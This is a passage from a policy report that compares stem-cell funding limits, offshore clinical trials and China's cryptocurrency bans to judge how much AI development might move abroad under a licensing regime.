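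Moves within the country changed more. In November 2004 California's voters approved Proposition 71, which promised $3 billion for stem-cell research over ten years. Among hESC researchers outside California who changed city, the share moving to California rose from about 5% in 2003 to about 12% in 2006, then fell back to around 7%. Researchers already in California also became less likely to leave.

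*Migration of Stem Cell Researchers to California* (California State Controller's Office, 2008) lists 58 academic scientists who had come to the state since January 2005. Of these, 46 came from institutions in other American states and 12 from institutions abroad, including Martin Pera, a prominent human embryonic stem-cell researcher from Monash University in Australia. The list doesn't count departures, and many of the scientists on it were young and had to move somewhere after finishing their training. But it shows that scientists were moving to the United States for stem-cell research while the federal limits were still in force.

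Publication records miss scientists who responded to the funding limits by switching to another subject before publishing on human embryonic stem cells, wherever those scientists live.

In August 2010 a federal judge temporarily blocked all federal funding for human embryonic stem-cell research. *Policy uncertainty and the conduct of stem cell research* (2011), a survey, found that policy uncertainty also affected scientists who did not use embryonic cells. Of 370 researchers, 50 said they were delaying plans for embryonic work and 34 said they were shifting away from it, according to California Healthline's *Survey*.

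### How much research the United States lost

Scientists can also stay put and do less of the restricted work. Furman and colleagues tried to measure this through citations, on the reasoning that a biologist who builds on a discovery nearly always cites the paper that announced it. Their method had four steps:

1. They took 16 important hESC papers from a report that the NIH had prepared just before the policy.
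2. For each year from 1996 to 2007 they counted the later papers that cited these, and sorted them by whether the corresponding author worked in the United States or abroad.
3. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference (RNAi), a way of switching off genes. American laboratories had pioneered it at about the same time, scientists thought it similarly important, and no government had restricted it.
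4. They compared how the balance between American and foreign research changed in the two fields.

If $h$ is the number of American hESC papers for each foreign one, and $r$ is the same ratio for RNAi, the last step in simplified form estimates

$$R = \frac{h_{\text{after}} / h_{\text{before}}}{r_{\text{after}} / r_{\text{before}}}$$

An $R$ of 1 would mean the policy made no difference. Suppose American and foreign scientists each published 100 hESC papers a year before the policy, and afterwards the Americans published 120 a year and the foreign scientists 200, while the ratio of American to foreign RNAi papers stayed the same. $R$ would be 0.6, a shortfall of 40%, even though the Americans were publishing more than before.

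Furman and colleagues concluded that American hESC research was 35 to 40% below what they would otherwise have expected, with most of the shortfall between 2001 and 2003. They also tried two other comparison groups: research on adult and animal stem cells, and unrelated papers published next to the hESC papers in the same journals.

| American shortfall in hESC research | Compared with RNAi | Compared with other stem-cell research | Compared with neighbouring papers |
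|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% | 28% (not statistically significant) | 37% |
| 2002–2003 | 59% | 36% | 46% |
| 2004–2007 | 29% | None | 23% |

By 2007 the shortfall against RNAi was no longer statistically significant, although the best estimate was still about 21%.

The drop in 2001 came too early for the August policy to explain much of it. Furman and colleagues suggest that uncertainty after the 2000 election had already discouraged the research. But they also estimate that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication, so much of the work published in 2001 must have begun before the election was decided.

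It is also hard to derive a leakage rate from $R$, because $R$ falls both when American laboratories slow down and when foreign ones speed up, perhaps because they see an opening. Furman and colleagues also estimated how hESC research as a whole grew relative to RNAi, but the margin of error, from a fall of more than 40% to a doubling, is too wide to show how much of the American shortfall foreign laboratories made up.

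### How American scientists recovered

Output fell by an average of about 33% at the 25 leading American research universities and returned almost to normal after 2003. At other American institutions, it fell by about 46% and recovered only partly.

Rich universities could find other money and pay for the duplicate laboratories that the rules required, but less famous universities that relied on the NIH could not. Harvard, for example, set up a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006.

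American scientists could also avoid the limits by working with foreign collaborators. Papers by purely American teams fell the most, while papers by Americans with foreign co-authors fell in 2001 and then showed no further effect. A partner in Israel or Britain could do the experiments on newer cell lines while the American laboratory did the rest. The restricted part of the work would then take place abroad without anyone emigrating, so a count of departing scientists would miss it.

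### A study that found no overall loss

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues concluded in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (2015) that the funding limits had no significant effect on the total amount of American human embryonic stem cell (hESC) research. They found 1,847 hESC papers from 1999 to 2010 in a large database of scientific articles. The American share was 34%, the same as for RNA interference (RNAi) research and slightly more than the 31% for other stem-cell research.

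The different periods probably explain much of the disagreement. Scientists published only 42 hESC papers in the five years after Thomson's discovery, so the years with the worst shortfall barely affect a total that runs to 2010. That total also includes more than a year after President Obama lifted the restriction.

The data also differ. Furman and colleagues tracked research that cited 16 early papers. An American laboratory that took a new direction and stopped citing those papers would appear to have left the field, but a search of titles and abstracts would still find its work.

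As the table shows, the later shortfall disappears when hESC research is compared with other stem-cell research. Furman and colleagues distrust that comparison because laboratories can easily switch between types of stem cell. The comparison could be biased in either direction. If biologists turned from embryonic cells to adult ones, American work on adult cells would grow and make the hESC shortfall look too large. If the policy discouraged students from studying stem cells at all, both fields would shrink and the shortfall would look too small. Such bias cannot fully explain why the shortfall disappears, though, because Vakili and colleagues found no gap with RNAi research either.

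Vakili and colleagues credited a paper to every country with an author on it, which makes joint work look more American. This probably matters little, because the shortfall Furman and colleagues found hardly changed when they counted every paper with at least one American address.

The two studies' findings are more similar than their conclusions suggest, since Vakili and colleagues also found that American research lagged at first and then caught up. American hESC research seems to have lost about three years of normal growth because of the policy, with more lasting damage at less wealthy institutions.

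The creation of new cell lines, the research that the policy targeted most directly, did shift abroad. A 2014 study by Moon and Cho, cited by Vakili and colleagues, found that American scientists did relatively less of this work than of other hESC research, while countries with permissive laws did relatively more, especially between 2002 and 2005. Creating new lines accounts for under a tenth of hESC papers, so even a large change there can be hard to see in the total.

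### State money as an outlet

Proposition 71 was to provide about $300 million a year, more than ten times what the federal government spent on hESC research in 2005, although the money could also fund other stem-cell work. Connecticut, New Jersey, Illinois and Maryland committed smaller sums. In 2007 the states together provided $250 million for hESC research, according to Vakili and colleagues.

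The number of hESC papers followed similar trends in all groups of states until about 2007, regardless of whether or when they funded the research. After that, it rose sharply in the states that had started funding in 2005 or 2006 and declined in those that never did. California alone produced 30% of American hESC papers. The existing strength of California and Massachusetts may explain some of the difference, but the timing is consistent with an effect of state funding.

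But state money cannot have started the national recovery, which Furman and colleagues date to 2004. New Jersey awarded the first state research grants only in December 2005, and lawsuits held up California's money until April 2006. Private donors and foreign partners better explain the first two years. The promise of state money may still have kept people in the country. Levine told Capitol Weekly that California had played an important role in preventing emigration, and that most scientists would rather stay in the United States.

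### What foreign laboratories did

*Identifying Under- and Overperforming Countries in Research* (Levine, 2008) compared 16 countries' output of research on human embryonic stem cells (hESCs) with their output in less controversial fields. Britain, Israel, China and Singapore, which all had permissive rules, published more on hESCs than their other work would suggest. The United States published more than any other country, but less than its work in other fields would suggest. It had produced 47% of RNAi papers and 46% of molecular biology papers, according to the Harvard Stem Cell Institute's *The impact of federal policy on global competition in stem cell research*.

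Other specialists thought this too simple. Brian Salter of King's College London, quoted in Gawrylewski's *Policies stymie stem cell progress*, objected that counting papers ignores the quality of journals and the rules on patents and clinical trials. Lori Knowles of the University of Alberta was not convinced that the results supported Levine's conclusion.

Countries may also have had reasons of their own to invest in the field. Georgia Tech reported that Levine thought China and Singapore, which were both trying to build up medical research, had probably chosen hESCs partly because the United States was moving "so tentatively". Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which several people described American reluctance as an opportunity. These are accounts of foreign research substituting for American research. China appealed to some scientists in the United States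 as a place to work, but mostly to members of the Chinese diaspora, according to *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists*.

### Companies that the policy did not restrict

The 2001 policy did not restrict how companies spent their own money, yet American companies seem to have suffered too. *Public Research, Technology Licensing, and IP Commercialization* (Huang and Jong, 2014) covers 633 commercial projects to develop cell therapies and 868 deals between universities and companies around the world. After 2001, American companies started fewer projects than companies elsewhere, and more of those projects failed. The harm extended to therapies that did not use embryonic cells.

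Huang and Jong argue that biotechnology companies depend on nearby universities for discoveries, advice and trained staff. Investors also hesitate if they doubt that the underlying science will continue. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison would also reflect anything else that set American cell-therapy companies back after 2001.

If Huang and Jong are right, the restriction reduced commercial work that it did not cover, without driving the companies abroad. The relative decline in American projects does not show whether foreign companies did more work as a result.

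### From a funding limit to a licence

The stem-cell policy is weak evidence that few people would leave if AI developers needed a licence, because it left scientists so many ways to continue at home. Pedersen could have looked for a private donor, Rao joined a company, and a biologist in Ohio could apply for a job in California. A law against unlicensed training would close all of these routes to a developer without a licence, since neither private money nor a move to another state would make the training legal. But a developer could apply for a licence, whereas no biologist could apply for an exemption from Bush's cut-off date. A developer that expected quick approval might have less reason to leave than Pedersen had.

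Countries that restricted the research itself are a closer comparison, and they produced a much smaller share of hESC papers than of papers in two other fields. Vakili and colleagues classed ten countries as constrained, including Germany, Italy, France and Japan, and note that such countries typically banned hESC research but allowed work on other stem cells. Together the ten produced 11% of hESC papers, compared with 25% of RNAi papers and about 27% of papers on other stem cells. The same data show no such gap for the United States, which limited funding.

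Legal bans therefore appear to reduce domestic work far more than withholding grants does, although public opinion in those countries may also have discouraged scientists. The figures don't show whether the missing German and Italian research moved abroad or never happened. National shares add up to 100%, so when one group's share falls, the other's rises even if no foreign laboratory does more work.

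It is also unclear what counts as leakage here. Bush confined federal money to cell lines for which, in his words, "the life or death decision has already been made". If his aim was to stop taxpayers from paying for research that encouraged the destruction of embryos, foreign research did not undermine it. If his aim was to reduce the number of embryos destroyed anywhere, both foreign laboratories and privately funded American ones undermined it. None of these studies counted embryos. An AI licence has a clearer purpose in this respect, because a catastrophe caused by a model trained abroad could still harm people at home.

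Biologists could also continue their work abroad fairly cheaply. A grant of up to £1 million was enough to attract a leading scientist to Cambridge, and a foreign partner needed only a suitable laboratory and the right cells. A host country would need far more to replace a frontier developer's data centres, so an AI company might be under greater pressure to leave but less able to.

AI researchers could more easily copy how American stem-cell biologists collaborated with foreign laboratories. The biologists could legally plan experiments, analyse results and share authorship with a laboratory abroad that used forbidden cell lines, as long as no federal money paid for the forbidden part. An AI licence that covered only training inside the United States would allow the same division of labour. To prevent that, Congress would also have to restrict what Americans may do for unlicensed projects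 abroad.

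## Whether work moves while the home market keeps its hold: clinical trials

A drug company needs the US government's permission to test a new drug on people in Boston, but not to test it on people in Warsaw or Shanghai. It can use the foreign results to apply to sell the drug in the United States. Companies have moved a great deal of testing abroad under these rules. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still has some influence over how they run these tests, because it decides whether they can sell their drugs to Americans.

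### How a foreign trial can support an American approval

Companies usually test a drug in three phases. In Phase 1 they give it to a small group, often healthy volunteers, to check its safety and find the right dose. In Phase 2 they see whether it works in patients, and in Phase 3 they repeat the test on many more patients.

Federal law bars unapproved drugs from interstate commerce. To run a trial in the United States, a company must obtain an exemption by filing an Investigational New Drug application (IND). The FDA then has 30 days to review the plan and can stop the trial if the risk to participants looks unreasonable. That law does not extend to other countries, so a trial conducted entirely abroad needs no IND.

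The FDA will still consider the results of such a trial if certain conditions are met. Under a rule that took effect in October 2008, the company must have followed good clinical practice, an international standard for designing, running and recording trials. According to FDA guidance, this includes approval by an independent ethics committee and informed consent from participants. The FDA must also be able to inspect the site to check the data if necessary. Policy and Medicine's *Guidance for Acceptance of Foreign Clinical Studies Not Conducted Under an IND* (2012) explains that a separate rule applies when a company seeks approval based on foreign data alone.

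| Stage | Trial in the United States | Trial wholly abroad, without an IND |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone takes the drug | The FDA reviews the plan and can stop the trial | The FDA may not know about the trial |
| During the trial | The FDA can inspect | Only the host country's regulator and the ethics committee have authority |
| When the company applies to sell the drug | The FDA reviews the data, can inspect, and can reject the results | The same, and the company must show that it followed good clinical practice |

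Many companies used to file an IND for foreign trials even though the law did not require it. Filing can make the FDA more willing to accept the data, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key Considerations for Foreign Clinical Trials When Looking Abroad for Product Development* (2025). These companies accepted American supervision in return for a better chance of selling to Americans.

### How much testing moved

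The US health department's Office of Inspector General reported in *The Globalization of Clinical Trials* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2001) that the number of doctors and scientists running trials abroad under investigational new drug applications (INDs) rose from 271 in 1990 to 4,458 in 1999. The number of countries they worked in rose from 28 to 79. Growth was especially fast in Russia, Eastern Europe and Latin America. These figures exclude foreign trials without an IND, because the FDA had no database of them.

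Nine years later, the HHS Office of Inspector General (2010), in *Challenges to FDA's Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials*, examined the drugs and biological products the FDA approved in fiscal 2008. Of the 121 applications with enough information, 80% contained data from foreign trials. Foreign sites enrolled 78% of all participants, but a single Swedish trial with almost 83,000 people raised that share considerably. For drugs alone, the share was 57%.

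The shift abroad looks more like diversion than relocation, because most of this testing had not left the United States completely. Companies combined foreign and American data in 87 of the 121 applications and relied on foreign data alone in only ten. Most of the foreign participants (58%) were in Western Europe, not in poor countries with weak regulators.

China hosted less than 8% of the world's clinical trials in 2010, but it passed the United States in yearly registrations by 2020 and reached more than 5,000 a year by 2024, according to Stanford SCCEI's *China Is Now a Global Drug Innovation Powerhouse*. The shift is greatest in cancer research. Clinical Trials Arena reports that China's share of new cancer trials rose from 25% in 2016 to 55% in 2025, while the American share fell from 27% to 14%.

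The United States is keeping its position better in the earliest trials. BioCentury's *U.S. still top spot for Phase I trials* (2026) reports that the country hosted more Phase 1 trials than China between 2021 and 2025, though China was ahead in metabolic and immune diseases. That count comes from an American registry, which may miss trials that Chinese companies register only at home. New American trials of all phases grew by 12% in the year to early 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Technology (2026), so a falling share does not mean that testing in the United States is shrinking.

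Australia also competes for early trials, by letting companies running certain trials notify the regulator instead of waiting for its approval. An ethics committee must still approve the trial, and the regulator can inspect it and step in. Bollyky (2026) recommended a narrow version of this system for the United States in testimony to Congress, *Maintaining America's Leadership in Biomedical Innovation*.

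### Why companies test abroad

A company might run a trial abroad because costs are lower, patients are easier to find, or officials and ethics committees decide sooner, or because the company wants to avoid a rule. Only the last reason is clearly regulatory arbitrage, and it is hard to separate from the others.

*The Rheumatologist* cites an estimate that a mid-sized company with 60,000 patients in trials could save $600 million a year by moving trials to places such as India and South America. But interviews at multinational drug companies for *Clinical trial allocation in multinational pharmaceutical companies* found that recruitment and data quality seemed to matter more than cost. Interviewees may prefer to give scientific reasons for a decision that also saves money, but slow recruitment is itself expensive because it delays sales.

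Companies told the Inspector General in 2001 that they went to newer host countries partly to find patients who had never been treated for the disease being studied. An organisation that specialised in Russian trials said average recruitment at a Russian site was twice that at a Western European one, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. In one Polish study, faster approval and the supply of patients both helped doctors enrol 40 extra patients before ethics committees in some Western countries had approved the trial. *Current globalization of drug interventional clinical trials* cites reports that companies finished Phase 3 trials up to six or seven months earlier in low-cost countries.

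According to Bollyky, early trials in China are three to five times faster than American ones and cost a third to a half as much, partly because the American IND process is slower. The FDA's review takes only 30 days unless it halts a trial, so much of the American delay probably comes from hospital contracts, ethics reviews and preparing the application. Cuts at the FDA may have made the delay worse. In July 2026 its two main drug centres still had 18% and 16% fewer staff than at the start of fiscal 2025. Charlie Paterson of PA Consulting says in Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Reaffirms GCP Standards Amid Growing Concerns Over Foreign Clinical Trial Data* (2026) that a shortage of experts can lead to more cautious advice and more halted trials, and that companies are looking to foreign regulators for guidance.

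### What share is due to regulation

No study seems to have measured what share of American companies' foreign trials is due to American rules. The closest work is about China. Barwick, Xia and Xia (2026), in *From Free Rider to Innovator*, compared the growth of trials across diseases and tested several competing explanations. Their main candidate was a 2016 reform under which China's national insurance began to cover innovative drugs in exchange for price cuts. Prices of the covered cancer drugs fell by 66%, but sales volumes rose so much that revenue grew by 500%.

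Diseases that gained more insurance coverage also gained more trials, while diseases that gained none showed no systematic increase. Barwick and colleagues attribute the growth in cancer trials as follows:

- The insurance reform explains 43%, or about 439 of the 1,004 additional trials in 2024 compared with 2016.
- Growth in scientific knowledge and the arrival of scientists from the United States together explain 24%.
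- Faster approval of trials, China's adoption of international standards and its industrial subsidies together explain less than 1%.

That leaves about a third unexplained. Faster approval may also matter more than the last figure suggests. A shorter article with the same title, *From free rider to innovator*, estimates that China's 2015 reform of trial approvals raised the number of trials by 8%. *Improving Regulation for Innovation*, which looks at the same reform, finds that trials surged for the types of drug whose approval times improved. Even so, 8% is small next to China's total growth of 172% relative to the United States.

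Domestic Chinese companies also accounted for 88% of the increase after 2015, so multinationals that moved research to China can explain only a small part of it. But this method cannot show how much American rules pushed companies out, because it compares diseases and those rules applied to every disease at once.

India is a rougher test because the country that tightened its rules was a host. In 2013, after criticism from its Supreme Court and a parliamentary committee, the government introduced stricter regulation, including compulsory compensation for injuries and deaths in research. The following year, DNA India's *Clinical trials drop by 50 per cent* reported that trials had fallen by roughly half. *Regulatory developments in the conduct of clinical trials in India* mentions companies moving to other countries. Some of the fall was probably due to confusion about the new rules rather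 than their strictness. Still, the fall suggests that companies will quickly drop one host among many when its rules become burdensome, which is much easier than giving up the American market.

### The herpes vaccine trial on St. Kitts

In one case, the wish to avoid oversight was explicit. William Halford, a professor at Southern Illinois University, had developed a herpes vaccine containing a live, weakened form of the virus. He and the filmmaker Agustín Fernández III founded the company Rational Vaccines to develop it. Between April and August 2016, Halford tested the vaccine on 20 people on the Caribbean island of St. Kitts. Neither an ethics committee nor the FDA reviewed the trial, according to KFF Health News' *Offshore Human Testing Of Herpes Vaccine Stokes Debate Over U.S. Safety Rules*.

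The consent forms included a complaint about the FDA's "one-size-fits-all approach" to drug approval, according to AJMC. They also included a notice that the vaccine did not meet the usual manufacturing standards. Bartley Madden, an investor, called the trial "a test case" and hoped that Americans would hear about it and demand action against the FDA.

Yet the company still wanted to sell in the United States. Fernández planned to send the data to the FDA and to continue testing offshore if the agency rejected it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump adviser backs offshore testing of herpes vaccine*. The trial had no ethics committee, so it did not meet the conditions for foreign data, and the company had put people at risk for results that it probably could not use for approval. A scientific journal also rejected Halford's paper, partly because the trial lacked that oversight,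 Caribbean News Service reported. A company run by the billionaire Peter Thiel still invested after the trial had ended.

Participants had trouble finding anyone to take responsibility. The health ministry of St. Kitts and Nevis said that nobody had approached it about the trial and that it would investigate, according to *Bypassing an IRB Review, Researchers Held Herpes Vaccine Trial on an Island*. The university at first denied responsibility because Halford had worked through his own company. It later opened an inquiry, which preliminarily found "serious noncompliance" with university rules and US regulations (KFF Health News' *Unregulated Herpes Experiments Expose Black Hole of Accountability*). Halford had died of cancer in June 2017, before the trial became a scandal.

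A Colorado woman who took part in the St. Kitts trial reported possible side effects to the FDA. So did a Texan who said Halford had injected him earlier in Illinois and feared the vaccine had given him a new type of herpes. Neither felt that the university or the FDA had handled their questions properly, according to KFF Health News' *Years before heading offshore, herpes researcher experimented on people in U.S.* Some participants sued. In April 2018, KFF Health News reported that the FDA had opened a criminal investigation into the trial and injections Halford had given in Illinois hotel rooms in 2013. The FDA would neither confirm nor deny this to CNN (2018), and the company said it was moving to a more "classical" approach.

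Such cases seem to be rare. Robert Califf, who had led the FDA until January 2017, could not think of another American team that had gone abroad without setting up an ethics board. He thought doing so was wrong, though it might be legal. But regulators might never learn of a secret trial. They learned of this one largely because the company advertised its success and journalists asked questions.

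### Why the FDA keeps some control

Most companies that test abroad behave differently from Rational Vaccines, because a foreign trial is worth far less to them if the FDA rejects it. They have to consider the FDA's requirements years before they apply. They obtain ethics approval, choose hospitals that keep good records, and arrange for American inspectors to visit if asked. The FDA has no legal power over a hospital in Shanghai, but it can refuse to accept the hospital's data in an American application.

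The FDA sometimes objects to foreign evidence. In February 2022, an FDA advisory committee rejected data from China alone as support for approving the cancer drug sintilimab. But in April 2025, the FDA approved another cancer drug, penpulimab, with support from a trial conducted only in China. FDA inspectors had visited three of the trial's investigators, according to Goodwin's *FDA Sharpens Its Pencil and Oversight Tools on Global Clinical Trial Data*.

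On September 2, 2026, four senior FDA officials published a warning about foreign trials. Audits had found invented participants, false laboratory results and concealed side effects. The officials promised more foreign inspections, including of Phase 1 trials, and more publicity when a site refuses access. They wrote that companies relying on data from sites the FDA has been unable to inspect should "think again". Lawmakers had gone further in August, after reports of three deaths in separate gene therapy trials in China. BioSpace's *FDA raises bar for foreign site inspections as China trials surge* reported that they wanted the FDA to reject Chinese data unless it had recently audited the site.

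Goodwin notes that the requirements are long-standing, so the statement is mainly a promise to enforce them. The government is also trying to make testing in the United States more attractive. Operation TrialBlazer, a programme announced in June, is meant to shorten early drug development by up to a year. The FDA has proposed halving the application fee for drugs with at least one Phase 1 trial anchored in the United States after October 1, 2027.

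### Where that control runs out

The FDA's threat to reject data depends on its finding out how the trials were run. For applications approved in fiscal 2008, it had inspected 45 of 6,485 foreign sites (0.7%) and 1.9% of domestic ones. It inspected no sites in Peru, which supplied 13,628 participants. Officials said inspectors usually had a week for a foreign visit, including travel, and needed visas and translators.

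McGuire, Sellers and Muldowney (2025), in *A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes*, counted 2,836 routine inspections from 2017 to 2023, of which 29% were abroad. Inspectors found nothing that needed correcting in 84.5% of foreign inspections and 79.8% of domestic ones. Bollyky cites this study but told Congress that 93% of inspections were in the United States, which does not match the study's figures.

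This is some evidence against the idea that foreign trials are generally worse. But McGuire and colleagues all work for the FDA, and they left out inspections that a site had refused or that complaints had prompted. Routine inspections are normally announced in advance and cover trials that a company has already submitted, so they reveal little about early trials the FDA doesn't know about. UConn Today's *The FDA's Lax Oversight of Research in Developing Countries Can Do Harm* (2021) describes foreign trials with fraudulent data and patients who did not know they were taking part.

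A simple model shows why control over sales works better for late trials than for early ones. Suppose that a company cares only about money and faces no penalty in the host country. It will follow an FDA requirement if

$$p \times q \times V > C$$

where $p$ is the chance that the drug gets as far as an American application, $q$ is the chance that the FDA would then discover a violation and reject the drug because of it, $V$ is the value of approval, and $C$ is what the company saves by ignoring the requirement. Take a drug that would be worth $2 billion. In Phase 3, with $p$ at 60% and $q$ at 20%, a violation has an expected cost of $240 million. In Phase 1, with $p$ at 10% and $q$ at 2%, it costs only $4 million. A shortcut that saves $10 million would be foolish in the late trial and profitable in the early one. (The figures are invented, but most new drugs do fail before anyone applies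 to sell them, and the FDA inspects late trials more.)

$V$ also varies between companies. A Chinese company that plans to sell only in China does not need American approval, and the insurance reform made the Chinese market much larger. The FDA gains influence if the company hopes to license its drug to an American partner, as more Chinese companies now do, but the company may have finished its early trials by then.

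Even a perfect inspection after a company applies for approval would come too late for anyone the trial had harmed. The Inspector General made this point in 2001, and Bollyky repeated it to Congress 25 years later. The delay matters most in Phase 1, because doctors know least about the drug then and healthy volunteers have no medical benefit to gain. If the drug fails in Phase 1, the company may never apply, and the FDA may never learn that the trial happened.

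As with the stem-cell limits, the leakage rate depends on what the rules are meant to achieve. If the aim is to keep unsafe drugs away from American patients, little protection is lost when a trial moves, provided the data are reported honestly, because the FDA still decides on approval. If the aim is to protect trial participants, a move can cancel much of the benefit, or very little of it when the host country has a capable regulator, as Germany does.

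A licence needed only to release an AI model would resemble the FDA's control over drug sales, and could work well against dangers that come from customers' use of the model. It would not prevent harm during training or internal use. Before anyone applied to release the model, thieves could steal it from a foreign data centre, or its developer could lose control of it while testing it or using it for research. A government could also make market access depend on how the model was trained, but officials would usually learn of a breach only afterwards, and a developer with no plans to sell in the United States could ignore the conditions. The harm might also spread much further than in a drug trial, where it falls mainly on the participants. To prevent such harm, a government would need some control over the work itself, wherever it takes place.

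## How fast firms with few fixed assets move: cryptocurrency exchanges and miners

A drug company that tests abroad still needs hospitals, patients and, usually, American approval. A cryptocurrency business needs much less. Bitcoin and similar currencies are digital money that no central bank issues. Computers around the world keep a shared record of payments, and the rest keep working if those in one country drop out. If any industry can escape national rules by moving, it should be this one. China restricted the industry in 2017 and again, more harshly, in 2021, which tested whether it could.

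Exchanges, traders and miners each had to decide whether to leave. Exchanges run markets where traders, their customers, swap ordinary money for cryptocurrency. Miners own specialised computers that guess numbers until one fits, and the first miner to find it adds the next batch of payments to the record and receives new bitcoins. An exchange is mostly software and staff, and a trader needs only an account, but a miner has warehouses full of machines that use a lot of electricity.

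### What China banned

China tightened its rules in steps:

- In January 2017 the central bank began inspecting the three largest exchanges and pushed them to charge trading fees. In February all three stopped customers from withdrawing bitcoin, and most platforms did not lift the halt until about the end of May.
- In September 2017 regulators banned companies from raising money by selling new digital tokens, and decided to close the exchanges. According to Caixin Global's *China's Major Bitcoin Exchange Throws in Towel, More to Follow* (2017), a source close to the regulators said that bitcoin itself was not the target and that people could still trade "off the exchanges".
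- In June 2021 provincial governments shut down mines, and the authorities told banks and payment companies to stop supporting cryptocurrency transactions.
- In September 2021 ten agencies declared all cryptocurrency business illegal. The People's Bank of China's *Notice on Further Preventing and Resolving the Risks of Virtual Currency Trading* also covers foreign exchanges that serve people in China over the internet, and makes those exchanges' staff inside China liable.
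- In February 2026 a new notice replaced the 2021 one. It kept the ban on mining and added a rule about tokens that Chinese-controlled companies issue abroad.

### Where the exchanges went

The exchange BTCChina announced in September 2017 that it would stop trading at the end of the month. Fortune (2017) reported that the company also ran an international exchange from Hong Kong, and that its co-founder Bobby Lee said business would carry on as before. Because the Hong Kong exchange was already running, the company could leave the mainland within weeks.

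Binance had started in Hong Kong that same year. It moved its headquarters to Malta on March 23, 2018, according to *Cryptocurrency comovements and crypto exchange movement* (Disli, Abd Rabbo and colleagues, 2022), which links the move to the Chinese crackdown and to Malta's new legal framework for cryptocurrency businesses. So Binance chose a country with rules written for its industry over one with no rules. Investors seem to like such rules too, since the market rose strongly on news of legal frameworks designed for cryptocurrencies, according to *Regulating cryptocurrencies*, from the Bank for International Settlements.

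Exchanges reacted within days of the September 2021 notice. Binance and Huobi stopped registering new users in mainland China, and Huobi promised to drop its existing ones by the end of the year, KrASIA reported. Singapore was a favourite destination. The mining company Bitdeer was based there, and Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, reportedly lived there, three years after his company had moved to Malta.

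The South China Morning Post's *China's cryptocurrency veterans flee their home market* counted at least 21 Chinese companies that were withdrawing from China that autumn. Only some of them relocated their operations. Others just stopped serving Chinese customers, and SparkPool, which had coordinated the work of many miners, ended its service to all customers. Some of the withdrawals were incomplete. Huobi still let new users choose Hong Kong or Taiwan as their location, and people in China could still open a Binance account with an email address instead of a phone number.

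Companies also kept using foreign subsidiaries to do what they could not do at home. *Key Takeaways from Notice No.42* (Liao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes Chinese businesses that issued tokens through offshore companies they controlled, while enforcement concentrated on the mainland. The 2026 notice, written more than eight years after China closed its exchanges, forbids this without official approval, wherever the company is registered.

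### How far moving protected Binance

After leaving, Binance quickly became the world's largest exchange, and more of its customers came from the United States than from any other country, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*. Because it served Americans, U.S. law required it to register with the government and guard against money laundering, even though its headquarters were abroad.

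In 2019 Binance announced that it would block American customers from its main exchange, and it opened a separate one for them. It then worked to keep the most valuable American customers on the main exchange. Executives planned to help these "VIP" customers open new accounts in the names of offshore entities, and employees phoned to encourage them to supply information suggesting that they were outside the United States.

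Moving did not protect Binance from the American government, whose citizens it wanted as customers. In November 2023 the company pleaded guilty, agreed to pay $4.3 billion and accepted an independent monitor for three years. Zhao also pleaded guilty and resigned. The penalty was more than two and a half times the $1.6 billion of profit Binance made from American users between August 2017 and October 2022.

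Relocating had still given Binance about six years before the 2023 fine. For much of that time, people could trade by giving only an email address. Between 2018 and 2022, the exchange matched $898 million of trades between Americans and people in Iran, in breach of US sanctions, and the fine could not undo them. The punishment also depended on who was in office, and President Trump pardoned Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, in October 2025. US prosecutors would have found it much harder to reach an exchange that actually turned away every American.

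### Whether traders follow

An exchange's customers might leave even if the exchange stays. Brian Feinstein and Kevin Werbach of the University of Pennsylvania looked for such departures in trading data from 56 exchanges. Feinstein and Werbach (2021), in *The Impact of Cryptocurrency Regulation on Trading Markets*, used event studies, which compare the amount of trading on the days around an announcement with the amount that would normally have been expected:

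$$A_t = V_t - \hat{V}_t$$

Here $V_t$ is the actual volume on day $t$, $\hat{V}_t$ is the predicted volume, and $A_t$, the abnormal volume, is the difference. Researchers add up $A_t$ over the days around each announcement and average the totals across many announcements. If new rules drove traders to foreign exchanges, this average should be clearly negative for domestic exchanges.

Feinstein and Werbach tested 89 regulatory events, including new licensing regimes, court decisions and fraud cases, in countries such as the United States, China, Japan and South Korea. Almost none had a detectable effect on trading in the country concerned. In *The Dog that Didn't Bark* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020), they argued that if even cryptocurrency traders, who can switch exchanges easily, do not flee from regulation, governments should worry less about flight in industries that are harder to move.

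That would be good news for anyone who wants to license AI, but the argument has two problems. The first is that the estimates are very imprecise. Feinstein and Werbach acknowledge in The Regulatory Review's *Does Regulation Chill Cryptocurrency Trading?* that for some types of American event they could not rule out either a complete stop in trading or an increase of more than 100%. Failing to detect an effect in data this noisy does not show that the effect is small.

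Second, switching may not be so easy. Customers can usually trade only in their local currency, partly because they need a local bank account, as Dufouleur (2026) explains in *Bitcoin Market Segmentation and Regulatory Effect*. In May 2017, a bitcoin cost on average 20% more in South Korea than in dollars. If traders could move freely between countries, they would have closed this gap by buying where bitcoin was cheap and selling where it was expensive. Traders who stay may therefore do so because they can't easily switch, rather than because they are indifferent to the rules.

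Other studies do find that regulation affects local markets. *Global Bitcoin Markets and Local Regulations* covers six markets that had 99% of world trading in early 2018, and finds that regulation discourages local trading for some time, though less so in countries with open financial markets. Dufouleur studied prices instead of volumes, and used the dates when rules took effect instead of the dates when governments announced them. Partial bans, mostly on banks' dealings in cryptocurrency, pushed local prices away from the dollar price, while rules that made the market more transparent brought them closer. These effects appeared only in the long run, so a study of the days around an announcement could easily miss them.

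### What happened when China closed its exchanges

Near-bans have much more visible effects than ordinary rules. Borri and Shaknov (2020), in *Regulation Spillovers across Cryptocurrency Markets*, found an unprecedented drop in Chinese trading after the authorities severely restricted it. Trading in Korean won, Japanese yen and US dollars rose sharply, as did trading on Chinese peer-to-peer markets, where individuals trade directly with each other.

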